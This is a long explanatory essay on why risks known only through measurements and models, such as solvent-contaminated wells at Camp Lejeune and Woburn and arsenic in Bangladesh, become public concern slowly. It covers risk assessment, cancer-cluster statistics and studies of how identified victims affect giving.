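# Why risks known only from measurements and models are slow to become public concern

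## What makes a risk abstract, and what counts as public concern?

An abstract risk is a danger that people know about only through measurements, statistics or models, because those exposed to it cannot perceive it. Examples include solvents in groundwater, radon gas in a basement and the thinning of the ozone layer. Visible harm, by contrast, is damage that people can see or feel, or can attach to a particular victim, place or event. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have long asked why the public and governments seem to react more slowly to abstract risks than to visible harm. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and polls find high levels of worry about tasteless pollutants in drinking water. These well-known facts are hard to reconcile with a common answer, that numbers do not move people. Testing that answer properly requires deciding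 what makes a risk abstract and what counts as public concern.

"Invisible" is close in meaning to "abstract" but not identical. In *Risk and Crisis Communication about Invisible Hazards*, Skotnes, Hansen and Krøvel (2021) studied how Norwegian municipalities handled radon, mould, asbestos and gas leaks. They define invisible hazards as risks that people cannot see and often cannot touch, taste or smell, so that they must depend on information from third parties. They also include the virus behind COVID-19, but the label fits it less well because the illness soon becomes noticeable, whereas with some contaminants both the cause and the damage go unnoticed.

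### From a water sample to a risk figure

Suppose a solvent has leaked into the ground under a town. Somebody first has to find it in the water. To estimate how dangerous it is, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then uses a method that the National Research Council set out in 1983. Assessors ask whether the solvent can cause a given disease, how the probability of harm changes with the dose, and how much of it people take in, and they combine the answers into a risk figure.

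A technician draws a sample from a well, and a laboratory reports a concentration. This is the most reliable observation in the chain, but it covers only one well on one day, and only the substances the laboratory tested for.

Where groundwater has not been tested, contamination can only be estimated with a model. Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) built a national model for PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in non-stick cookware and fire-fighting foam. They analysed 1,238 groundwater samples for 24 of the more than 12,000 types of PFAS, worked out how factors such as urban development and well depth affected the results, and trained a machine-learning model to estimate the probability of contamination everywhere else (USGS, 2024). They then added figures on how many people in each area drink groundwater. *Predictions of groundwater PFAS occurrence at drinking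 water supply depths* (Tokranov, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) reports that 71 to 95 million people in the lower 48 states may rely on groundwater with detectable PFAS. USGS warns that this estimate covers water before any treatment, gives no concentrations, and does not apply to single households, which can only know by testing their water.

Assessors next consider exposure, which includes how much of the water people drink, for how many years, and whether they also breathe the substance in or absorb it through the skin. They can measure some of this, but they have to estimate most of it over a lifetime of drinking tap water.

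The longest inference is estimating the dose-response relation, which links the amount of exposure to the probability of harm. According to EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment*, controlled studies on humans would give the best evidence, but ethical objections usually rule them out. Epidemiologists can study populations that have already drunk the water, but they generally lack accurate records of how much each person took in, and other exposures complicate the results. So toxicologists often test animals at doses far above those people encounter, then extrapolate from animals to humans and from high doses to low ones.

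How they go down to the low dose depends on how they think the chemical does its damage. If there seems to be a threshold below which the body copes, they typically take the highest dose that produced no adverse effect and divide it by safety margins, commonly ten for the difference between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. If there is no threshold, or if the chemical is a carcinogen and nobody knows how it works, EPA's usual default is a straight line from the bottom of the observed data to zero dose and zero harm. The steepness of the line is the slope factor, and the calculation is then a single multiplication:

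Cancer risk = exposure × slope factor

In an invented example, a dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, after conversion to human terms, gives cancer to an additional 10% of those exposed. The slope factor is the added risk divided by the dose, or 0.1 divided by 0.1, which is 1. Someone who takes in 0.001 milligrams per kilogram per day for life then has an excess risk, meaning a probability of harm beyond the usual rate, of 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Nobody has observed a tumour at that dose, and the figure comes from extending a line down from a dose 100 times higher. EPA typically starts the line from a cautious statistical limit on the dose, so the true risk may well be lower.

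The last step, which also uses no new observations, is to multiply the excess risk by the number of people exposed to get the expected number of extra cases.

### Twenty cases among eight thousand

Suppose, again for illustration, that all 20,000 people in a town drink this water and that it adds 1 in 1,000 to each person's lifetime risk of cancer. The contamination would be expected to cause about 20 extra cancers. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) estimates that 39 in 100 Americans will develop cancer during their lifetime. At a background rate rounded to 40%, the town would have about 8,000 cases even if its water were clean.

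Even with clean water, the town would not have exactly 8,000 cancers, because the total varies by chance. If cases occur independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 20,000 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 69 cases. The expected number of extra cases from the contamination is less than a third of that. The contaminated town would have fewer cancers than an identical town with clean water about four times in ten. A statistical test that gives a false alarm in 5% of clean towns would flag the contaminated town about 9% of the time. For the excess to reach two standard deviations, nearly a million people would have to drink the water.

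The neighbours have no better chance, because the extra cases, spread over eighty years, come to one every four years, among roughly a hundred a year that would have happened anyway. An extra case looks like any other, so the extra patients are statistical victims, meaning that their number can be calculated but nobody can identify them.

This arithmetic understates the investigator's difficulty because it assumes that everyone stays put for life and that the background rate is known exactly. *Cancer Cluster Investigations* (Goodman, LaKind and colleagues, 2014) describes several practical problems. Most cancers take decades to develop, and by then some of the exposed people have moved away and newcomers have brought exposures from elsewhere. Cancer registries usually record a patient's current address but not earlier ones, and a complete count of cases can take up to two years.

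Extra cases are easier to detect when the disease is rare. The lifetime risk of kidney cancer is 2.2% for American men and 1.3% for women, according to the American Cancer Society's *Probability (%) of Developing Invasive Cancer During Selected Age Intervals by Sex* (2026). If all 20 extra cases were kidney cancers, they would add to an expected total of about 350, with a standard deviation of about 19. That would still not be enough to be sure of a real increase, but it would be much closer. If a cancer normally affected only a handful of people in the town, 20 more cases would be obvious. Some of the most informative clusters on record involve rare cancers, such as mesothelioma among people who worked with asbestos.

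Residents report many suspected cancer clusters. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 official investigations since 1990 that began with a suspicion that a community had too much cancer. The investigations covered 567 cancers of concern. Health agencies confirmed an increase for 72 of them, or 13%, and linked three to a suspected exposure. Only one investigation found a clear cause. Some of the other concerns must come from people seeing patterns in chance, while some may reflect real harm that the method is too weak to detect, and the results cannot separate the two. A negative investigation of a small town is therefore poor evidence on whether its water is safe or whether the risk figure is far too high, because it cannot distinguish a town with 20 extra cases from a town with none.

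### Hazards that need instruments

In *Risk Society*, first published in German in 1986, the sociologist Ulrich Beck (1992) built a theory of modern society around hazards that people cannot perceive directly. He argued that industrial societies had begun to fight over the distribution of hazards much as they had fought over the distribution of wealth. People directly experience having or lacking an income, but radiation and chemical residues become visible as hazards only through what Beck called the "sensory organs" of science (theories, experiments and measuring instruments). He thought people could perceive older dangers with their own senses. The opening chapter, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution* (1986), describes sailors who fell into the Thames in the early nineteenth century and choked to death on its fumes rather than drowning.

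The history is a bit too neat, since cholera in the same century could travel in water that looked and tasted clean. The argument about knowledge holds up better, and it applies to visible damage as well as invisible hazards. A laboratory finding of pesticide in breast milk becomes a risk in Beck's sense only when someone adds a causal explanation connecting it to distant farms and chemical plants, and nobody can perceive that connection directly. Anyone could see that German forests were dying, but as long as people blamed bark beetles or sloppy foresters, they had no industrial risk to argue about.

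Beck also gives an example of a harm that lies entirely in the future. In 1985 West Germany's council of environmental experts reported that nitrate from fertiliser had barely reached the deep groundwater people drank, but might reach it years or decades later. A test of the drinking water at the time would have found little wrong.

He was also suspicious of averages, since if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. Averaging over the town can hide a local harm in the same way. Suppose all 20 extra cases fall on one street of 200 people, where 80 cases are expected with a standard deviation of about 7. Residents would have a fair chance of noticing the increase, but not if the same 20 cases were spread over the whole town.

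Dependence on science also puts a burden on whoever warns of a risk. Seo (2024), in *Environmental Risks, the Leverage of Risk Information and Data*, examined news articles about pollution at the Radford Army Ammunition Plant in Virginia. People who claimed there was a risk tended to present scientific information, while those who denied it did not need the same level of proof. The finding comes from only one plant, but it is what we would expect from Beck's account.

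In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*, the literary scholar Rob Nixon (2011) treats the problem as one of storytelling. He uses "slow violence" to mean destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, over long periods and large areas, and that people typically do not regard as violence. His examples include toxic drift, climate change and the radioactive aftermath of the 67 American nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. He argues that news media favour events, and these harms have no single moment to report. He adds that politicians and voters treat environmental action as "critical yet not urgent" because elections come every two or four years, while the benefits of prevention arrive later, when someone else is in office. Nixon supports this with cases and readings of texts. His hypothesis about attention is plausible, but he does not test it against slow harms that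 did get attention.

Resilience's *Slow Violence* (2021) credits Thom Davies with a good objection to the phrase "out of sight": out of whose sight? The people who live with slow violence usually notice it. Marshall Islanders whose babies were born without limbs knew without a model that something was wrong, but nobody powerful was paying attention. In the town of 20,000, even the victims cannot know that they are victims. Better listening would help the islanders but not the town, where an argument can start only from the risk figure.

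### Concern, salience, behaviour and policy

If the town's water company publishes the figure, residents might worry, let it affect their vote, buy filters, or get a new regulation. Any of these responses can occur without the others, though writers on risk often treat them as one reaction. The evidence that they can occur separately is strongest for worry and votes.

Concern is the worry people report when asked about a risk. In March 2026, 56% of US adults said they worried "a great deal" about pollution of drinking water, the largest share for any of eight environmental problems in Gallup's *Americans' Rating of Environment Hits New Low*. UPI (2026) reported that the poll sampled 1,000 adults, with a margin of error of 4 points, and that the share among Republicans was 38%.

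Salience is how high an issue ranks among everything else people care about or vote on. A standard measure is the open question Gallup asks Americans about the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), about 1% name the environment, pollution or climate change, combined.

Part of the drop from 56% to 1% comes from the wording of the questions. Someone who worries a great deal about tap water can still answer "immigration" when asked for the most important problem. People express more concern when they are asked about named problems one by one. In the Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026), where people were asked this way, 39% of adults called climate change a very big problem for the country, against 74% for the role of money in politics. Low salience is therefore compatible with a lot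 of sincere worry, though it does mean that a politician who ignores the worry may face few consequences.

Protective behaviour, meaning what people do to reduce their own exposure, can lag even when the information is personal. Skotnes and colleagues cite research on radon in which householders learned that their homes had high levels and what that could do to their health, but most still did not fix the problem.

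Policy can move independently of public concern. In the same Gallup poll, 63% said the government was doing too little to protect the environment, the highest share since the question was first asked in 1992. Over the preceding 15 months, the Trump administration had eased standards for coal plants, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Americans’ View Of Environment Hits New Low Ahead Of Earth Day*. Rules can also protect people who are unaware of a risk. By October 2024, EPA had set enforceable limits for six types of PFAS in public water supplies, which protect customers whether or not they have heard of the chemicals. The limits don't cover private wells, whose owners are responsible for their own testing and treatment, so the USGS map helps them only if it worries them enough to send off a sample.

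Warnings about advanced AI also rest largely on tests of what the systems can do, and on extrapolation from the results.

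## What happened when measurements showed that groundwater was contaminated?

In 1982, a laboratory told Camp Lejeune, a US Marine Corps base in North Carolina, which industrial solvents had seeped into its well water. The base didn't close any wells for another two and a half years. In Bangladesh, by contrast, many households switched to a different well within a year of learning that theirs contained too much arsenic. In both places, only a test could reveal how contaminated the water was, so the abstractness of the risk cannot by itself explain why the base took so much longer to act.

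### Camp Lejeune

On 1 October 1980, a Navy official took water from all eight of the base's supply systems, and a laboratory tested it as one combined sample. The laboratory found 11 volatile organic compounds, a group that includes many solvents, each at the lowest level its instruments could reliably detect. GAO's *Defense Health Care* (2007), a history that the US Congress's audit office compiled from more than 1,600 documents, reports that an environmental official at the base took this to mean "no problems", but noted that the systems might have looked different if tested separately. They probably would have, because mixing eight supplies dilutes the contamination in any one of them, so Beck's objection to averages applies here.

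That same month an Army laboratory began testing two of the systems for by-products of chlorination, because a federal limit on them was coming. Other chemicals kept interfering with the test in water from Hadnot Point, the system that served the barracks, an industrial area and the base hospital. William Neal Jr., the laboratory's chief, wrote "Water highly contaminated" on a report that October, according to the journalist William R. Levesque. Over the following year the laboratory flagged four of its eight Hadnot Point samples in this way. The Navy's regional engineering office kept the results, intending to wait until all the planned testing was complete. The base's environmental staff learned of this in July 1981, asked for the results and received them in August.

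In May 1982 a private laboratory telephoned the base to report cleaning solvents in two water systems, and in August it sent the figures in writing. One sample from Hadnot Point contained 1,400 parts per billion (ppb) of trichloroethylene (TCE), a metal degreaser. Samples from Tarawa Terrace, a family housing area, contained 76 to 104 ppb of tetrachloroethylene (PCE), a dry-cleaning solvent. EPA later set the legal limit for each at 5 ppb. The laboratory added that these chemicals were "more important from a health standpoint" than the by-products it had been hired to look for.

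Former officials gave GAO three reasons for taking no further steps. They knew little about the two solvents, no enforceable limit existed yet, and the results varied, with two July samples from Hadnot Point containing only 19 and 21 ppb. They attributed the high readings to spilt paint or a laboratory error. They did not know that the base rotated its wells, so the contaminated ones supplied the system only on some days. The officials also recalled that the levels were generally below EPA's non-binding guidance. For PCE, this is true only of the guidance for exposures of one or ten days. For long-term exposure, EPA had suggested 20 ppb as the level at which it expected no harm, and every Tarawa Terrace sample was about four or five times that.

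This account was given from memory more than twenty years later, and former residents dispute parts of it. Mike Partain (2010), who was born on the base, told Congress that the Navy's and Marine Corps' own documents show a very different course of events after the first warnings. A panel chartered by the Marine Corps found no cover-up but criticised poor communication between the offices involved.

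The wells closed because of a separate Navy programme to find old waste sites. A contractor sampled individual wells instead of the mixed, treated water, and found 1,600 ppb of TCE in one of them. The base shut it on 30 November 1984 and had closed ten by 8 February 1985, including one with 3,200 ppb. GAO found no document that tied the decision to any particular concentration. In 1982, a reading of 1,400 ppb in the mixed water had prompted no action. The new readings may have made a difference because they came from particular wells, which the base could shut off, and were much harder to blame on the laboratory.

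The commanding general described the contamination to residents as milder than tests had shown. In April 1985 he told families at Tarawa Terrace that two wells were off line because of "minute (trace) amounts" of organic chemicals, and asked them to use less water until a new supply line was ready. Nobody had told the families that one of those wells had tested at 1,580 ppb of PCE, so if they did not worry much, that is not evidence that measurements fail to concern people.

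### Working out what people had drunk

Families lived in base housing for two years on average, so anyone who fell ill later would usually have been living elsewhere. Investigators also had no pre-1982 measurements of the solvents in drinking water. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR), the federal body that studies health at toxic waste sites, decided to calculate the missing concentrations month by month.

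The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina's *Camp Lejeune Water Litigation* (2025) describes the method. For Tarawa Terrace, ATSDR simulated how groundwater moved under the base, then how PCE travelled with it from a dry cleaner's across the street to the supply wells. It then worked out what reached the treatment plant with a simple mixing rule:

Concentration in the supply = sum of (each well's flow × its concentration) ÷ total flow

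If a well with 1,600 ppb supplies a tenth of the water and the other wells are clean, everyone's water contains 160 ppb, or none on days when that well is off. The contaminant level in the water depends heavily on which wells were running. Monthly pumping records survived only for 1978 and for parts of 1981 to 1985, so ATSDR ran the model many times with varied inputs to see how much the results changed. Hadnot Point was harder to model because it had several sources of pollution and nobody knew when most of the waste had gone into the ground.

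Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council for a review, which came out in 2009. As the council's parent body, the National Academies, announced in *Scientific evidence of health problems from past contamination of drinking water*, the council thought the evidence too limited to show whether the water had made people ill. The data on past concentrations allowed only crude estimates of exposure, and the council recommended simpler calculations for Hadnot Point than ATSDR was planning. It did not expect further studies to settle the matter, so it advised the government not to wait for an answer before deciding what to do for the people affected.

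According to the National Research Council's *Contaminated Water Supplies at Camp Lejeune* (2009), crude exposure estimates can hide a real effect. If researchers wrongly sort people into exposed and unexposed groups, and the mistakes are unrelated to who got sick, the difference in illness between the groups tends to shrink. ATSDR had already made this kind of error in its 1998 study of pregnancies, which counted births in one housing area between 1968 and 1972 as unexposed although the area was then receiving Hadnot Point water. According to ATSDR's *Camp Lejeune Timeline*, the discovery of further exposures also led the agency to remove its 1997 health assessment, which had judged cancer in adults unlikely, from its website.

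Five scientists who had advised ATSDR called some of the conclusions in the council's report "puzzling and in some cases erroneous" in a statement published by The Pump Handle (2009), a public health blog. Mustafa Aral (2009), an engineer who had worked on the models, wrote a long rebuttal of the council's comments on them. These critics were close to the agency and therefore not neutral, but the council's prediction about further research can now be checked against later studies.

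*Evaluation of mortality among marines and navy personnel* (Bove, Ruckart and colleagues, 2014) compared Camp Lejeune with Camp Pendleton, a Californian base with no solvents in its water, and used the modelled concentrations to rank Marines by cumulative exposure. *Evaluation of mortality among Marines, Navy personnel, and civilian workers* (2024) counted deaths up to 2018 among 159,128 service members from Lejeune and 168,406 from Pendleton. Overall, 12.1% of the Lejeune group had died, compared with 12.5% of the Pendleton group. After adjustment, the death rate from kidney cancer was 21% higher at Lejeune, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% lower to 54% higher. The rise in kidney cancer deaths may well be real, but it cannot be distinguished from chance even with 40 years of records on more than 300,000 people.

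### Janey Ensminger and the laws of 2012 and 2022

Jerry Ensminger, a retired Marine sergeant, lost his daughter Janey to leukaemia in 1985, when she was nine. He first heard about the contaminated water on the television news in 1997. Partain developed breast cancer at 39 and began looking for other men with the disease who had a connection to the base. The two spent years searching the archives and testified to Congress repeatedly.

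In 2012 Congress passed a law, part of which was named after Janey Ensminger, that gave veterans and their families health care for 15 conditions without requiring veterans to prove that the water had caused their illness. The National Research Council had recommended something similar, but its report was not named after a child. The Camp Lejeune Justice Act of 2022 went further and let people sue if they had spent at least 30 days on the base between August 1953 and the end of 1987. *Judge tosses reports by DoJ expert witness in Camp Lejeune water contamination* (2026), from the North Carolina public radio station WHQR, credits the two men with turning personal tragedies into momentum for the 2022 act.

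The victims' stories surely mattered, though how much is hard to say. Experiments give some reason to expect that one identified child moves people more than a total number of victims does. But the 2022 Act was one section of a much larger bill for veterans harmed by toxic exposures, which few members of Congress would want to vote against. The stories were also weak statistical evidence. Roughly 1 man in 800 gets breast cancer in his lifetime. If half of the million people who may have drunk the water were men, several hundred of them would have developed it even if the wells had been clean, so a list of dozens of cases, though alarming, does not show an excess.

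About 750 people had filed claims against the government by January 2007. After the 2022 Act the number passed 400,000 (Public Radio East, *Key ruling issued in the Camp Lejeune toxic water litigation*, 2025). To prove causation, plaintiffs must show the dose they received, which has brought the models back into dispute. Government lawyers tried to exclude ATSDR's reconstruction as evidence of what individual plaintiffs had drunk. Their argument had some support, because ATSDR had told families that the models could estimate only typical monthly levels, not their daily exposure. In December 2025 the judges refused to exclude the reconstruction (WHQR, 2025) and called the government's position inconsistent because the government had relied on the same work before (WFDD, 2025). In June 2026 they held that the Act does not relax the usual standards for expert evidence (Mealey's, *Camp Lejeune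 Orders Set Standards For Experts, Allow Some Offset Of Damages*, 2026).

### Red and green wells in Bangladesh

From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh encouraged villagers to sink shallow tube wells with hand pumps instead of drinking from ponds and rivers, which spread diarrhoea. The groundwater was largely free of germs, but in much of the country it contained arsenic from natural sediments. Estimates of the number of people at risk run from 35 to 77 million, according to *Belief Formation of Risks of Arsenic in Bangladesh*, a summary by the anti-poverty research centre J-PAL. Arsenic has no taste or smell, and it takes years to cause skin lesions, heart disease and cancer.

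Between 2000 and 2003, field workers tested nearly five million wells for arsenic. They painted the spout green if the water met the national standard of 50 micrograms per litre and red if it did not. About 1.4 million wells were painted red. Marking each well was useful because arsenic levels vary a great deal over short distances. A family can learn very little about its own pump from a warning about the district, and a family whose spout is red may find a green one a few minutes' walk away.

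Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues (2007), in *Can information alone change behavior?*, studied what households did after testers came to the door with the arsenic result for their well. The arsenic under a house was unrelated to its owners' wealth or education, so households with safe wells could be used to estimate how many would have switched wells without bad news. An unsafe result raised the probability of switching within a year by 37 percentage points. Those who switched spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before to avoid something they could not perceive. General information about arsenic, without a result for the household's own well, did not change behaviour.

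This is about the best evidence there is that measurements can change what people do, but many households with unsafe wells kept using them. *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication* reports that explaining the risk more fully did not lead more people to switch wells. Everyone in the trial learned their well's arsenic level and whether it was above the standard. In half of the trial, the testers also gave a more accurate account of the dose-response relation, explaining that less arsenic is always safer, whatever the standard, and encouraged people to look for the lowest level they could find. The estimate of the effect on switching was precise enough to rule out a large benefit.

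Well switching increased more with time than with explanation. Among households with unsafe wells, the share that had switched to another well doubled between 2005 and 2008. But by 2008, 22% of households no longer remembered their well's test result, and some of them kept using unsafe wells or stopped using safe ones.

A later trial, in 112 villages of the Sonargaon district between 2015 and 2017, charged households for the test (J-PAL's *Demand for Information on Environmental Health Risk* sets out the design). Tarozzi, Maertens and colleagues (2021), who ran the trial, found that only about one household in four would buy a test at roughly 60 US cents. About a third of the buyers who learned that their well was unsafe switched to another. Two additions nearly doubled that share. One was an agreement among neighbours, made before the results were known, to share whichever wells turned out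 safe. The other was a metal plate on the pump showing its status. Neither gave the well's owner any new information about arsenic, but the agreement spared people the awkwardness of asking for a neighbour's water after the results came in.

There is now fairly good evidence that switching wells helped. In *JAMA* in 2025, Fen Wu and colleagues reported on nearly 11,000 adults in the Araihazar district whose urinary arsenic researchers had measured repeatedly over about two decades. People whose levels fell from high to low had about the same risk of dying from chronic disease as people whose levels had been low all along. The study is observational, and people who cut their exposure may also have looked after themselves in other ways, but the repeated measurements make it much stronger evidence than a comparison of villages.

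### Private wells in Ireland and Maine

Most owners of private wells in rich countries do not test their water regularly, even though they have money, access to laboratories and usually some idea that groundwater can be contaminated. In Ireland, about 750,000 people, or 16% of the population, drink from unregulated private wells, according to *Risk communication approaches for preventing private groundwater contamination* (Mooney, O'Dwyer and Hynds, 2020). Many of these wells are close to farmland and septic tanks, and Ireland's rate of infection with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* was nine times the EU average. By one estimate, 16% of owners had tested their water, up from 11% in 2016. A national campaign of inspections, leaflets and grants began in 2012, but protective habits such as septic tank maintenance mostly did not change, and some became slightly less common.

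Testing is more common in Maine, where about half the population uses private wells and arsenic often occurs naturally. Flanagan, Marvinney and Zheng (2015) surveyed households in 13 towns there. Of the 525 that replied, 78% said that somebody had tested their well, but for half of these the test was more than five years old. Most of those who believed they had tested for arsenic could not remember the result. Respondents agreed that arsenic could do serious harm but did not feel that it would harm them. Households were more likely to have tested for arsenic if they knew whom to call, thought testing would not take long, or had neighbours who tested.

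Mooney and colleagues interviewed 50 experts from Ireland, elsewhere in Europe and North America, who named cost, lack of knowledge and social norms as the main obstacles. Owners also tend to trust a well they look after themselves. These explanations overlap, and surveys cannot really separate them, because people who have never tested their wells will find reasons when a researcher asks. Campaigns in North America have done better than Ireland's, with measured improvements of 46% in behaviour and 48% in awareness. *Private Groundwater Contamination and Integrated Risk Communication* (Mooney, Lavallee and colleagues, 2022) concludes that giving owners information about risk is not enough by itself.

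People on public supplies can react quite differently from private well owners to news of contamination. Claassen, Hartmann and Wuijts (2021), in *How to Address Consumers’ Concerns and Information Needs*, gave 510 Dutch adults information about GenX, a type of PFAS found in drinking water in the south-west of the country. Their perceived risk rose even though the amounts were within the safety limits, but it rose less when the text was tailored to what consumers wanted to know. Many people in the Netherlands assume that safe water contains nothing harmful, so even a tiny amount shocks them. They can also blame a company for the contamination, while an Irish farmer whose well water fails a test can blame only himself and perhaps his own septic tank.

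Well owners in Maine also have to suspect a problem before they get a measurement, whereas in Bangladesh testers came to people's homes, tested for free and told them the result. Maine owners who seem indifferent to a measurement have often just never ordered a test.

### Woburn

In Woburn, a small city north of Boston, people fell ill before the contamination was measured. Doctors diagnosed Anne Anderson's son Jimmy with leukaemia in 1972. She kept meeting other local families affected by leukaemia and began to suspect the water, whose taste and smell residents had complained about for years. State officials would not test it at one person's request. In May 1979 the police found 184 barrels of chemical waste on a vacant lot near two of the city's wells, G and H. The state then tested the wells, found 267 ppb of TCE in well G, and closed both within days.

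Anderson and her minister, Bruce Young, put a notice in the local newspaper asking to hear from families with cases of childhood leukaemia. With help from Jimmy's doctor, they marked the replies on a map. Twelve children had fallen ill, and six of them lived close together in the east of the city, which got most of its water from wells G and H. State and federal investigators confirmed in 1981 that Woburn had had 12 cases over about a decade, when 5.3 were expected. An excess that size would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Seven extra cases were noticeable because childhood leukaemia is rare, whereas twenty extra cancers of all kinds in the invented town would not be.

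The sociologist Phil Brown called this "popular epidemiology", in which lay people collect the evidence on a disease themselves, bring in experts on their own terms, and treat the search for a cause as inseparable from the question of who is responsible. In Woburn, Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos of Harvard's school of public health trained local volunteers, who carried out more than 5,000 telephone interviews about pregnancies and childhood illness. The researchers combined the answers with a model of how water from wells G and H had spread through the city's pipes. Lagakos, Wessen and Zelen (1986) found that children with leukaemia had, on average, received more of that water than other children.

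Critics objected that volunteers from an angry town might have influenced the answers, and that families with a sick child remember the past in more detail. More generally, residents usually notice a cluster first and draw the boundary around it afterwards, and almost any scatter of cases contains a tight group somewhere. Most of the 428 official cluster investigations that Goodman and colleagues reviewed did not confirm an excess of cases, so a resident's map can justify an investigation but is weak evidence on its own. A later study for the state, by Costas, Knorr and Condon (2002), compared 19 children who had leukaemia with 37 who did not. The odds of leukaemia were about eight times higher if the mother had drunk water from the wells during pregnancy, but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 95. They did find a significant trend of more disease with greater exposure. Woburn's residents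 were probably right, but it took a couple of decades to gather enough evidence to say so.

Eight Woburn families sued two companies, W. R. Grace and Beatrice Foods, in 1982. Four years later a jury found Grace negligent and cleared Beatrice. The judge ordered a new trial, and Grace settled for a reported 8 million dollars. The case became the subject of a bestselling book and then a film, both titled *A Civil Action*. Children had died, there were companies to sue, and Love Canal had just drawn the national press to toxic waste. Any towns that drank similar amounts of TCE without a visible group of sick children would have given reporters much less to write about.

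### Nitrate in Canterbury

In 1985, West German experts warned that nitrate would take decades to reach the deep groundwater. The same process is now well under way in Canterbury, a dairy region of New Zealand, where nitrate from fertiliser and cattle urine has been building up in the aquifers for years. In surveys of more than 300 monitored wells, the regional council, Environment Canterbury, found that nitrate was rising in around 60% and exceeded the national limit in about one in ten. The limit of 11.3 milligrams of nitrate-nitrogen per litre is meant to protect bottle-fed babies from a blood disorder.

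Whether lower levels cause cancer is much less settled. Schullehner and colleagues (2018) followed 2.7 million Danish adults and found 16% more colorectal cancer among those with the most nitrate in their water than among those with the least. The increase began at less than a tenth of the legal limit. Some epidemiologists in New Zealand think that the studies taken together do not establish a causal link. No resident could notice or map a 16% increase in a common cancer.

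Nitrate contamination still became a political issue, even though the risk was abstract, no victim had been identified, and the evidence consisted of well tests and disputed epidemiology. In September 2025, a few weeks before local elections, the councillors voted by nine to seven to declare a "nitrate emergency". The farmers' organisation Federated Farmers dismissed the declaration as a stunt. It did not limit herd sizes or fertiliser use, and the national government had already stopped regional councils from issuing new freshwater plans while it rewrote the rules. The issue set farmers, whose industry earns much of the region's income, against environmentalists.

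### What people had besides the number

People seem to need a result for their own household before they will act privately, or close to it. In Bangladesh, general information about arsenic had no effect until somebody tested the family's well. But a household result is not sufficient, since some householders with high radon readings did not fix their homes and some owners in Maine had forgotten their results. The best-supported explanation for why some people acted and others did not is that some had an easy alternative. A Bangladeshi family could walk to a neighbour's pump the same afternoon, whereas reducing radon means hiring a contractor. Sonargaon is the only one of these cases in which researchers randomly varied how easy the alternative was to use, and making it easier nearly doubled the response to an identical measurement.

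Bangladesh also shows that people can act without a culprit or a named victim. The arsenic was natural, and the agencies that had promoted the wells had good intentions. Victims and culprits seem to matter more when the people affected can't fix the problem themselves and have to persuade a legislature or a court. The evidence for this is weaker, since Woburn and Camp Lejeune are famous because their campaigners succeeded. The comparison leaves out bereaved parents who wrote to officials for ten years without success, and nobody knows how many there are.

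In the two American cases, Anne Anderson drew her map after the state had closed wells G and H, and Jerry Ensminger heard about Camp Lejeune's water twelve years after the base had shut its last contaminated well. The victims won research, health care and the right to compensation. But contrary to the usual story, people in both places stopped drinking the solvents because laboratory tests had found them in particular wells, and officials could shut those wells and use others.

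## Do people respond less to numbers than to stories and experience?

Congress named part of the 2012 Camp Lejeune law after one girl, Janey Ensminger, although as many as a million people may have drunk the contaminated water. Many psychologists would explain this by saying that people act largely on feelings, and that numbers produce very little feeling. This explanation combines several claims: that one identified victim moves people more than many statistical victims, that people learn about danger more from their own experience than from stated probabilities, that stories persuade better than statistics, and that a danger far away or far in the future seems unreal. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

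### One child or three million

In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked why people who make great efforts to rescue someone in distress ignore genocide. His answer relies on affect, the quick feeling that something is good or bad. One person in need holds our attention and is easy to picture, which produces a feeling that leads us to help. As the number of victims grows, they become harder to picture and the feeling fades, which Slovic called psychic numbing.

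Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) report the best-known experiments on this question in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and described her poverty. Others gave statistics, such as that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. In the first experiment, half the participants also read a short lesson explaining that people typically react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. In a later experiment, some participants received both Rokia's story and the statistics.

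| What people read | Average donation out of $5 |
|---|---|
| First experiment: Rokia | $2.83 |
| First experiment: statistics | $1.17 |
| First experiment: Rokia, after the lesson | $1.36 |
| First experiment: statistics, after the lesson | $1.26 |
| Later experiment: Rokia | $2.38 |
| Later experiment: statistics | $1.14 |
| Later experiment: Rokia and statistics | $1.43 |

Rokia received more than twice as much as the millions of statistical victims, but the lesson halved donations to her without raising donations to the other children. Adding statistics to her story lowered the average donation by almost a dollar. In a final experiment, people who had just done arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just written down their feelings about words such as "baby", while donations to the statistical victims barely changed. If these results held generally, citing a figure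 for an abstract risk would weaken even a good story about a victim.

The first experiment had only about 30 people in each condition, and those who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the statistics, which weakens an explanation based on feeling. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, point out that the two letters differed in other ways. Only Rokia's letter had a photograph, told a story and explained how the money would help. It was also only about a child, while the statistics, presented as a list, included adults. When Hart and colleagues gave 1,085 Americans an appeal with the same wording for either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", the number of victims made no significant difference to people's feelings or to how much of a possible $50 prize they said they would donate.

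Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 comparisons of identified and unidentified victims in a meta-analysis and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, equivalent to a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Donations in the Rokia experiments had a standard deviation of roughly two dollars, so an effect of that size would be about 20 cents, compared with the original difference of $1.66. Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly for single victims, and most reliably for a photographed child who was poor through no fault of their own. Even in those cases, the correlation was seldom much larger than 0.1.

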